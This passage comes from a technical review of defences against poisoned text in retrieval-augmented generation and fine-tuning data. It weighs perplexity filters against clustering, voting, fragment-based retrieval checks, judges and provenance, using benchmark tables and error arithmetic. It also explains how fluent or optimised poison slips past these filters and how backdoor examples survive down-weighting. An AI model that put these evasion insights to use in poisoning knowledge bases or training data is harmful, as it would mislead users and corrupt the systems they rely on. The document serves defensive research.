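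Recalibrating the perplexity threshold on clean documents from the new collection restores the intended false positive rate, but it can't restore recall if those documents are as hard to predict as the poison.

### What a RAG system loses

A developer can measure how many answers a filter makes worse by asking the same questions with and without it while the knowledge base contains no poison. The number of clean passages removed doesn't show this. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) record four answers to each question, with and without a defence for both clean and poisoned retrieval.

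A test of one version of TrustRAG, though not of a perplexity filter, shows why it matters to compare results with and without a defence on clean data. With no poisoned passages present, switching on the defence raised the number of answers containing the attacker's false answer by 12 on 100 HotpotQA questions and by 9 on Natural Questions. The defence itself must therefore have changed the answers.

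Some of these answers may have mentioned the false claim only to reject it. In a related test with one poisoned passage, the defence appeared to prevent 20 false answers and introduce 20 new ones. Dahal and Xiong read these answers and confirmed 16 of the prevented ones but only 6 of the new ones. The total can therefore stay the same while many answers change, so a developer needs to compare the results question by question.

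The RAGuard paper reports the share of clean passages removed and answer accuracy when there is no attack. Each cell below lists them in that order.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text perplexity | 19.7% / 100% | 20.5% / 99.8% | 21.7% / 99.0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 13.6% / 100% | 12.4% / 100% | 8.5% / 99.6% |
| RAGuard | 4.3% / 100% | 2.5% / 100% | 6.3% / 99.8% |
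| TrustRAG | 20.5% / 74.2% | 47.2% / 90.6% | 33.1% / 86.5% |

Whole-text filtering removed about a fifth of the clean passages, with almost no visible effect on the answers. According to the paper, the clean text that RAGuard removes is generally irrelevant or low-quality. The same may be true of whole-text filtering, since a badly formatted passage can have high perplexity and contribute little to an answer.

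TrustRAG removed a similar share of the clean passages from Natural Questions, but the system answered only 74.2% of the questions correctly. Which passages a defence removes seems to matter more than how many. TrustRAG looks for groups of similar passages, and honest passages that answer the same question are likely to be similar. GMTP had few false positives, but they still lowered search quality by a quarter in one test.

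The perplexity results are encouraging, but the test could easily have missed real harm to the model's answers. It used 100 questions per collection, each with a definite answer, and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses. GPT-3.5 may have learned many of the answers in training, in which case losing a passage would hardly affect its responses. The sample is also small enough that a filter that spoiled 3% of answers would still have about a 5% chance of causing no errors in 100 questions.

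The questions may also have had several passages containing the answer. If any one of them is enough, the filter does damage only when it removes them all. The table shows how likely that is if the filter removes each passage independently.

| Passages containing the answer | All removed at an FPR of 19.7% | All removed at an FPR of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.002% |
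| 5 | 0.03% | Under 0.001% |

If three passages support the answer to each question, a filter that removes a fifth of the clean text would remove all the evidence for fewer than one answer in 100. If only one passage does, the filter would remove the evidence for about 20 in 100.

Many facts in an organisation's knowledge base appear in only one document, such as the dosage in a local treatment protocol or the part number for an old machine. These documents are also likely to contain names, numbers and specialist terms, so the filter's FPR on them may be well above its average. The language model is unlikely to have learned these facts in training, so if the filter removes the document, the user may get a guess or a reply that the information doesn't exist, with no sign that the filter caused it.

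Some measures of search quality can also miss the removal of relevant documents. Pathmanathan and colleagues count a search as successful if it returns at least one relevant document, so a defence could remove all the other relevant documents without affecting the score. A more demanding test would use questions that only one document can answer, and would include names, figures and specialist terms as often as they appear in the real system.

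### What a model loses in training

If a filter wrongly removes a document from a RAG knowledge base, the developer can fix the mistake immediately by restoring it, but restoring a wrongly removed fine-tuning example also requires training the model again.

Accuracy fell 3.0% when Wan, Wallace and colleagues filtered out half of their poisoned instruction data, which is the most direct evidence of how much filtering harms the model. The harm could be much greater when the poison is harder to find. In the code-completion tests, a filter would have had to remove most of the clean files along with the poison.

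Most research on deleting text by perplexity concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, where developers delete text (called pruning) to get a better model for the same amount of computation. *When Less is More* (Marion, Üstün and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of choosing what to keep from a large collection of web text. Perplexity worked better than scores that took more computation, and keeping text with mid-range perplexity usually worked best. Training on as little as 30% of the data could produce a better model than training on all of it.

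In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) pruned the training data for a 3-billion-parameter model using perplexity scores from a model with only 125 million parameters. Pruning raised the larger model's average score on a range of tasks by up to 2.04 percentage points. It also let the larger model match one trained on the unpruned data in up to 1.45 times fewer training steps.

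The best perplexity range to keep depended on the dataset. For Dolma, which is mostly web text, it was the middle half. For the Pile, which also includes a lot of academic writing, books and code, it was the half with the highest perplexity. A poison filter always removes high-perplexity text, so on a collection like the Pile it might remove some of the most useful training data.

These studies don't show that a poison filter will improve a model. They removed half of the data or more, while a poison filter typically removes a few per cent from one end of the perplexity range. Pretraining datasets are also so large that a developer can replace deleted pages with others. A fine-tuning dataset may have only a few thousand examples, many of them written specifically for it, and the developer may have no replacements.

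Whether deletion helps depends largely on *why* the text is improbable. During training, the model converts a raw score for each token, called a logit, into a probability. If the correct token has probability p, the derivative of its NLL with respect to its own logit is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

where z is the logit. A token with a probability of 0.99 gives a derivative of −0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 gives −0.95. Predictable text therefore changes the model very little, while improbable text can change it a lot.

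That change is useful only if there is a pattern to learn. Text can have high perplexity because its source has high entropy, as with random characters and serial numbers, or because the source diverges from the model, as with medical shorthand or an unfamiliar dialect. Training can reduce the divergence but not the entropy. Deleting random characters and serial numbers therefore does little harm and may prevent the model from memorising noise. Deleting shorthand or dialect removes the most useful training text if the model's users write that way.

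Suppose a hospital has 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 200 of which contain local abbreviations. A filter that removes the 5% of examples with the highest perplexity deletes 250, which could include almost all of the 200. In that case, the model would have few examples from which to learn the abbreviations. If the hospital filtered its test set in the same way, the test could miss the problem because few examples with abbreviations would remain. Developers should therefore measure the filter's effect on the model using unfiltered test data.

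Removing improbable *tokens* from the training objective is a gentler option. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) studied why fine-tuning on one task often makes a model worse at others. They found that responses written by a language model caused less of this damage than human-written ones, and attributed the difference to the model-written responses having fewer high-perplexity tokens. Excluding the high-perplexity tokens in human-written responses from the loss preserved performance on other tasks about as well as using model-written responses did.

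These results suggest that training on improbable tokens can do more harm than good when a model already has most of the skill it needs. They don't justify deleting whole documents, because the method keeps the excluded tokens as context and the model still learns from the rest of the response. The method could also work badly for teaching new facts, since the token that states a new fact, such as the name of a new chief executive, is often improbable.

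### Alternatives to deletion

Whether to delete flagged text depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the Natural Questions example, a filter with a 1% FPR flags about 60 clean passages for every poisoned one. Deleting everything it flags makes sense only if keeping a poisoned passage would do at least 60 times as much harm as losing a clean one. This might be true for a collection of jokes that many people can edit, where each clean passage is easy to replace, but it is much less likely for a hospital's treatment protocols.

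Deletion can also help an attacker. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* says an attacker may want to get clean documents blocked or honest sources distrusted. That damage is harder to undo if an automatic filter deletes text permanently.

Quarantining documents instead of deleting them makes mistakes reversible, but users still can't retrieve a document until the developer restores it. The delay matters little for a fine-tuning project that starts next month, but a lot for a knowledge base that people search for today's news. The system should record each query for which the retriever would have selected a quarantined passage. These records would show which documents people need, and a sudden rise in their number could mean that the threshold is badly set.

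**Down-weighting** reduces the influence of flagged text without removing it. During training, the developer can multiply a flagged example's loss by a number between 0 and 1, so a weight of 0.2 reduces its direct contribution to each update to a fifth. This would preserve some of the value of clean examples flagged by mistake, but it might not stop a backdoor, because a small number of poisoned examples can be enough. Giving 250 poisoned examples a weight of 0.2 may not have the same effect as including only 50, since repeated training could strengthen what the model learns from them.

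In a RAG system, the developer can lower a flagged passage's rank. This protects rare facts fairly well, because if only one passage answers a question, it may still be among the top results after the penalty. A poisoned passage on an obscure subject may stay there too. On a popular subject, other passages can replace a flagged one, so the penalty works better against poison and does less harm to clean text.

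**Human review** can correct the filter's mistakes, but it takes time. In the Natural Questions example, a reviewer would have to check about 27,300 flagged passages at an FPR of 1%. At one minute each, this would take 454 hours, or more than 11 weeks of full-time work, and the reviewer would find one poisoned passage an hour. With the same recall, the work would take 52 hours at an FPR of 0.1% and 12 hours at 0.01%.

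These estimates cover one pass through an existing collection. After that, the workload depends on how many documents are new or have changed. At a 1% FPR, 10,000 new documents a day would produce about 100 false alarms, which would take a reviewer 1 hour and 40 minutes to check. Thornton estimates 6.8 and 9.7 alerts a day for his two collections at an FPR of 0.01%. These figures are the FPR multiplied by the number of documents in each collection, so they amount to checking every document once a day. A system that skips documents a reviewer has already approved would produce fewer alerts.

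A reviewer may need more than a minute to spot fluent poison. They can recognise gibberish in seconds, but to find a false date in a well-written passage, they have to know the correct date or look it up. Reviewers may also become less careful when 98% of flags are false. Alon and Kamfonas cite this problem, known as alarm fatigue, as a reason to keep false alarms low.

Reviewing quarantined passages only when the retriever would have selected them would reduce the work. If it would have selected only 2% of the 27,300 flagged passages in a given month, a reviewer could check those in about nine hours and leave the rest in quarantine. The reviewer would also see the questions that led to each passage, which could make a planted answer easier to recognise. This doesn't work for fine-tuning data, because every example kept in the dataset can influence the model. For that data, the reviewer could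 start with flagged examples that come from unfamiliar contributors or are of a type that would be hard to replace.

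## Can it run alongside other defences?

A perplexity filter can run alongside any of the main defences against poisoned text, but it is useful only if it catches poison that the others miss. It often catches token-optimised poison that they miss, but for fluent poison it usually adds little except false positives.

### How errors combine

Suppose a system removes a document if either of two filters flags it. A poisoned document then gets through only if both filters miss it. If the filters miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the poison, and flag shares f₁ and f₂ of the clean text, the combined rates must lie within these limits:

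$$\max(0,\;m_1+m_2-1)\;\le\; m_{\text{combined}}\;\le\;\min(m_1,m_2)$$

$$\max(f_1,f_2)\;\le\; f_{\text{combined}}\;\le\; f_1+f_2$$

Two filters that each miss 30% of the poison would together miss 9% if their errors were independent, but still 30% if the same fluent documents passed both. If each filter wrongly flagged 5% of clean documents, together they would wrongly flag between 5% and 10%, or 9.75% if those errors were independent.

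Multiplying two filters' miss rates underestimates how much poison gets past both when a collection contains several kinds of poison. Suppose half the poison is gibberish that both filters always catch, and the other half is fluent text, of which each filter misses 60%. Each filter then misses 30% overall. Even if their errors on the fluent half are independent, both miss 36% of that half, which is 18% of all the poison. Multiplying the overall miss rates would give only 9%.

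A system could instead remove a document only if both filters flag it. If the filters' errors are independent, this would lower the false positive rate to 0.25% but raise the miss rate to 51%.

### RAGuard's theorem

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* includes a theorem that is supposed to guarantee a minimum answer accuracy for RAGuard. It assumes that the language model answers correctly whenever more than half of the k texts it receives are clean. Let ρ be the poisoned share of the knowledge base, β the share of poisoned texts that pass all three of RAGuard's tests, and p = ρβ. If p is below ½, the theorem states that

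$$\text{accuracy}\ge 1-e^{-ck},\qquad c=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12-p\right)^2p$$

The theorem assumes that β is at most the product of the three tests' miss rates, which requires the tests' errors to be independent or negatively correlated. But two of the tests use the same two numbers, the mean NLLs of a text's halves, so a fluent text is likely to pass both.

The theorem also uses the wrong share of poison. The 500 poisoned texts in the Natural Questions test make up about 0.02% of the knowledge base. If each has a 30% chance of passing the tests, the theorem's p would be 0.006%. But when a user asks a target question, RAGuard retrieves 15 texts, and up to five of them are poisoned. At the same pass rate, an average of 1.5 of five poisoned texts would remain. Poisoned texts tend to rank near the top, so these could make up 30% of the five texts given to the model.

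The constant c is wrong too. The proof uses a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often a random count far exceeds its average. With the paper's values, the bound gives c = (½ − p)²/(3p), so the theorem multiplies by p where it should divide. That version is valid only when p is at least ¼. A more general version gives c = (½ − p)²/(½ + p) for any p below ½.

With five texts, the published formula never guarantees an accuracy above 3.0%, and the guarantee falls to zero as the poison disappears. At p = 0.1, the guarantee is 2.6%. Correcting the constant raises it to 74%, and an exact calculation under the same assumptions gives 99.1%. The published guarantee is therefore far too weak if its assumptions hold, but an attacker can break them by getting several similar texts retrieved together.

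### What query similarity adds to perplexity

The RAGuard paper also tested parts of the method separately against PoisonedRAG. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the share of target questions answered correctly.

| Tests used | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the question | 30.5% / 70.2% | 79.8% / 28.7% | 50.2% / 57.9% |
| Perplexity of each half | 10.7% / 95.1% | 35.0% / 70.4% | 29.5% / 75.4% |
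| Whole-text perplexity and similarity | 19.0% / 85.4% | 42.4% / 64.2% | 26.4% / 81.0% |
| Full RAGuard | 3.8% / 99.9% | 7.6% / 97.3% | 5.9% / 98.8% |

If the tests' errors were independent, the full method would have a miss rate of 3.3% on Natural Questions, close to the 3.8% in the table. The similarity test therefore seems to catch much of what the perplexity tests miss on that dataset.

The other collections are less informative. The reported miss rate on HotpotQA is well below the 14.8% expected if the tests were independent, which is possible if they catch different poisoned texts. The miss rates for MS-MARCO contradict one another, as noted earlier, and so do some of the false positive rates. For example, on Natural Questions, RAGuard flagged 40.0% of clean texts without the test for the higher-scoring half, but 2.8% with it. The results support using both signals but don't show how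 much the second one adds. The 2026 retest suggests that the similarity test probably also helps less when the poisoned texts don't contain the question.

### Defences that compare documents

Perplexity scores each document alone. Several other defences look for suspicious relationships between documents, so they can catch fluent poison.

**Duplicate removal** computes a short code, or hash, from each text and deletes texts with matching codes. It takes little compute, but changing one character defeats it. In the RAGuard paper, a system under the PoisonedRAG attack answered 13% to 21% of target questions correctly with duplicate removal, and none without a defence. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that duplicate removal doesn't work against poisoned texts that an attacker generates independently.

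**Clustering** groups texts that are similar but not identical. *TrustRAG* (2025) divides the retrieved documents into two groups by their embeddings and treats an unusually dense group as suspicious. It then compares the remaining documents with the language model's own knowledge. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) also clusters documents and removes those closest to the centre of a cluster. It combines this with a semantic filter and a later check for conflicting information.

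*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, which uses clustering to estimate how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned. For questions that one passage can answer, it works as follows.

1. Divide the passages into two groups.
2. Find the five most heavily weighted words across all the passages.
3. If more than half of the passages contain most of these words, take the size of the larger group as the number of poisoned passages. Otherwise, take the size of the smaller group.
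4. Remove that number of passages, starting with those that most often appear in highly similar pairs.

Kim and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions with GPT-4o and four poisoned passages for every clean one. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 3% of the time, and the system answered 73% of questions correctly. The method took an average of 0.77 seconds per question and needed no graphics card. But both groups in step 1 contain at least one passage, so this version always removes something. If the system retrieves five clean passages, at least one is discarded.

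**Isolation and voting** limits how many answers a poisoned passage can influence. RobustRAG, the method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), splits the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group, and combines the answers. If only a few passages are poisoned, they can affect only a few of the answers, which makes a provable guarantee possible. In the GPT-4o test with four poisoned passages per clean one, however, most of the votes were poisoned, and the attack succeeded 84% of the time, with accuracy at 18%.

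A perplexity filter can help or hurt a majority vote among retrieved passages. Suppose the system retrieves three clean and two poisoned passages, each with one vote. If the poison is gibberish, the filter removes it before the vote. If the poison is fluent and the filter catches none of it, every false positive removes a clean passage's vote. Assuming independent errors, a false positive rate of 19.7%, the rate for whole-text filtering on Natural Questions without an attack, would let the poisoned passages outnumber the clean ones about 10% of the time and tie with them about 38% of the time. At a rate of 2.5%, they would outnumber the clean ones 0.2% of the time and tie 7% of the time.

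According to *TriShieldRAG*, layers that all judge the retrieved set as a whole share a weakness, so they don't protect independently. When most of the retrieved passages are poisoned, for example, clustering may flag the clean ones as outliers, and voting will favour the poison. A document's perplexity doesn't depend on what else the retriever selects, so a perplexity filter doesn't have this weakness. This is a good reason to add one to a system that relies on clustering or voting, provided the poisoned text has high perplexity.

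### Defences that test the retriever's choice

The two methods from Pathmanathan and colleagues look for text that appears in the search results because of a small part of its content.

**RAGPart** splits each document into N fragments and computes an embedding for each. It averages the embeddings of every set of k fragments, searches with each set of averages, and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. Five fragments give ten sets of three. If two fragments are poisoned, nine sets contain at least one of them but only three contain both, so the defence works if one poisoned fragment is too weak to dominate an average of three. It is fast at query time, but the system must store ten embeddings per document.

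RAGMask hides each short stretch of a retrieved document in turn and measures how much the document's similarity to the question falls. If the similarity falls sharply, RAGMask deletes that stretch. It then ranks the cleaned documents again. For 20 documents of 200 tokens each and a mask of ten tokens, this takes 400 extra embedding calculations per question. In tests without poison, RAGMask preserved retrieval of relevant documents slightly better than RAGPart did.

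Both methods also worked against poison that GPT-2 perplexity could not detect. The table gives average perplexities for the paper's attacks, each designed to get an irrelevant document retrieved. The ranges cover four retrievers.

| Documents | Natural Questions | FiQA |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 143 | 143 |
| HotFlip tokens in one place | 113–5,726 | 86–466 |
| HotFlip tokens spread through the text | 392–12,021 | 252–1,095 |
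| Copy of the question added | 119 | 100 |
| Fluent paraphrase by a trained model | 74 | 53 |

Perplexity missed the copied questions and the paraphrases because both averaged lower perplexity than clean documents. Against one retriever, even ordinary HotFlip documents averaged lower than clean ones. Adding perplexity to RAGPart or RAGMask would therefore help mainly with HotFlip poison, which both methods already reduce. All three miss a plain falsehood about the right subject, such as the paper's example, "The capital of France is Berlin", which is fluent and relevant throughout.

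**Hybrid retrieval** combines embedding search with keyword search, so a document optimised for one may rank lower in the other. A system can also use a reranker, a model that processes the question and document together to score their relevance, but neither method checks whether a document is true.

### Judges and records of origin

A language-model judge can compare what passages claim, which perplexity doesn't measure. Discern-and-Answer trains or prompts a model to find conflicts between documents. Kim and colleagues included it in their GPT-4o comparison, although it used its own answering model. It reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate to 31%, but the system answered only 25% of questions correctly. A judge can stop a wrong answer without finding the right one, especially if few clean passages remain.

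Another paper called *RAGuard* (2026) describes a different method, which checks whether removing a passage changes the answer. This could detect a fluent lie, but removing a clean passage also changes the answer if that passage is the only source of a fact. Such passages often contain unusual names and numbers, so a perplexity filter may flag them too.

Provenance, the record of where a document came from and who changed it, adds information that isn't in the text. A developer can require approval for new contributors, or trace and remove everything from an account that has supplied poison. Provenance also makes perplexity more useful, because the developer can test all the documents from one account as a batch. Provenance fails against a trusted insider or a stolen account. None of the combinations tested below includes it, so those tests don't measure how much it would add.

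### Partners for fine-tuning data

In fine-tuning data, the most useful partners look at what an example would teach the model.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues use **response clustering** to find groups of similar responses. Poisoned examples may have very different instructions but the same planted response, so a group can look suspicious even when every example in it is fluent. Clean datasets also contain repeated responses, such as labels and standard refusals, which could cause false positives.

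**Influence functions** estimate how giving one training example more weight would change the model's loss on a chosen test example:

$$I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Here z is the training example, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the test example is a harmful answer the model gave, training examples with strongly negative values made that answer more probable. The developer therefore needs to have seen the bad behaviour first, which a perplexity filter doesn't require. H is also far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so developers must approximate it.

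Gradient-based filters, such as *GradSentry*, can complement perplexity because examples that plant the same behaviour should push the model's weights in similar directions, even if their wording differs. But improbable tokens produce larger gradients, so a filter that used only a gradient's size would repeat much of what perplexity measures.

The fine-tuning studies described so far tested perplexity separately from these methods, so the overlap between their errors is unknown. In the film-review experiment by Wallace and colleagues, the embedding ranking found 42 of 50 poisoned examples and the perplexity ranking found 18. Adding perplexity could find at most the eight examples that the embedding ranking missed, or about three if the two rankings' errors were independent. A reviewer might have to read up to 604 more clean sentences to find those three.

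### Tests of combined defences

Zhang and colleagues benchmarked 13 attacks against seven defences, including perplexity. The defence they call hybrid, TrustRAG, combines clustering with the model's own knowledge and has no perplexity filter. Each cell in the table gives the attack's success rate, then answer accuracy, on Natural Questions.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
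|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no retriever access | 62% / 27% | 60% / 27% | 31% / 43% | 5% / 68% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, a targeted attack | 88% / 4% | 89% / 4% | 26% / 46% | 4% / 70% |
| Jamming by injected instructions | 85% / 15% | 85% / 15% | 53% / 42% | 1% / 75% |
| Phantom | 0% / 99% | 4% / 96% | 14% / 84% | 0% / 82% |

The perplexity filter never reduced an attack's success by more than two percentage points. The Phantom attack failed in this benchmark, so its results show roughly how much each defence lowers accuracy when there is little to defend against. TrustRAG lowered it by 17 points and the perplexity filter by three. TrustRAG is the best of these defences under attack, but a system that uses it all the time would answer ordinary questions less accurately. TrustRAG may also do worse on private information, which the language model can't check against its own knowledge.

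Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, measured several layers together against fluent poison on Natural Questions, with one poisoned document per question.

| Defence | Attack success | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 1× |
| Hybrid retrieval and reranker | 41.5% | Not given as a multiple |
| Isolation and voting, five passages | 38.2% | 5× |
| All of these, five passages | 25.6% | 6× |
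| All of these, ten passages | 21.3% | 11× |

If the two retrieval defences and voting reduced the attack's success independently, combining them would give an attack success rate of 27.6% with five passages. The measured rate was slightly lower, at 25.6%, so the defences overlapped little. However, the results don't include answer accuracy or clean-data loss, which are needed to judge the combination because a defence that withheld every answer would also reduce the attack success rate to zero.

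Layers can overlap much more. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested every combination of its layers. A retrieval-stage defence improved the result by 0.435 on its own, but by only 0.148 when added to a later defence that checked the answers. It removed poisoned passages that the later defence would have rejected anyway, and the later defence still withheld some correct answers.

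An extra layer can also improve search quality, even when it doesn't stop more attacks. In the other *RAGuard*, the check on removed passages stopped every measured attack by itself, while a retriever trained to resist poison still allowed 7.2% of attacks. Adding that retriever to the check raised one measure of search quality from 0.259 to 0.314.

### Order and interference

If every filter judges documents separately by fixed rules, the order of the filters affects the running time but not which documents remain. The filters that need the least compute should usually go first. But a perplexity filter that removes 1% of a mostly clean collection reduces a language-model judge's work by only 1%. Running the judge only on documents the perplexity filter flags would save much more, but it would miss any fluent poison that the filter passed. A developer who can't run the judge on every document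 could run it on the flagged documents and a random sample of the rest.

Order matters more when one defence changes the text. Some systems have a language model paraphrase documents before retrieval. This can remove optimised tokens while keeping a false claim, and it gives clean and poisoned text the same fluent style. The developer should therefore compute perplexity on the original documents. They should also compute it before applying RAGMask, because deleting words from a clean document can leave broken sentences with high perplexity. Paraphrasing the user's question doesn't affect document scores, though it can change which documents the retriever selects.

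Running another filter first also changes the normal range of perplexity scores. Suppose a collection has 10,000 clean documents, and 500 of them score above the perplexity threshold. A filter for badly converted files removes 200 of those 500. The old threshold now flags 300 of the remaining 9,800, or 3.1%. If the developer recalibrates the threshold to restore the 5% false positive rate, it flags 490, including 190 that it would previously have kept. Recalibrating after every clean-up can gradually remove good text.

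The retriever also filters texts before the perplexity or similarity tests run, so a threshold for retrieved documents needs to be calibrated on clean retrieved documents. The RAGuard paper describes setting the similarity threshold at the 97.5th percentile of scores from a random sample of the knowledge base. If those scores measure similarity to the user's question, about 67,000 texts in Natural Questions would exceed the threshold. These would include the 15 most similar texts, which are the ones RAGuard retrieves, so the test would flag every retrieved text. The reported false positive rate of 4.7% for this test suggests that the experiments used a different calibration.

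### When the false positives are worth it

Qian also tested a perplexity filter separately from the layered defence, using GPT-2 and a threshold of 50. The 95th percentile of clean Natural Questions passages was 48.6, so the filter should have wrongly flagged just under 5% of them. It caught 94.2% of the poison from an earlier attack called Joint-GCG but only 8.7% of the fluent poison.

Adding this filter to the five-passage combination would reduce the fluent attack's success from 25.6% to about 23.4%, if the filter's errors were independent of the other layers'. That is a small gain for losing up to one clean passage in 20. Against Joint-GCG, which succeeded 62.8% of the time without a defence, the filter alone could reduce success to about 3.6%. Losing those clean passages could be worthwhile if the developer had good reason to expect that attack.

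A fair comparison also keeps the total number of false positives the same. Suppose another defence misses 20% of poison at an FPR of 5%, and 30% at an FPR of 2.5%. The developer could run it at 2.5% and add a perplexity filter that also runs at 2.5%. Assuming independent errors, if the perplexity filter missed 5% of the poison, the two together would miss 1.5%. If it missed 95%, they would miss 28.5%, which is worse than the 20% missed by the other defence alone at an FPR of 5%.

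The filter also becomes less useful as the other defences improve. With 500 poisoned texts in Natural Questions, a perplexity filter with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about seven clean texts for every poisoned one. If another defence had already removed 400 of the poisoned texts and the filter caught 80% of the rest, the ratio would rise to about 34 to one. If the remaining 100 were fluent and the filter caught only five of them, the ratio would be more than 500 to one.

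Those clean texts may be part of the defence. When Zhang and colleagues added more texts with correct answers to Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and to 3% with a larger addition. A filter that removes correct texts but misses the poison weakens this protection. A developer can check for this by running the existing defences with and without the perplexity filter, on both clean and poisoned collections, and comparing the answers.
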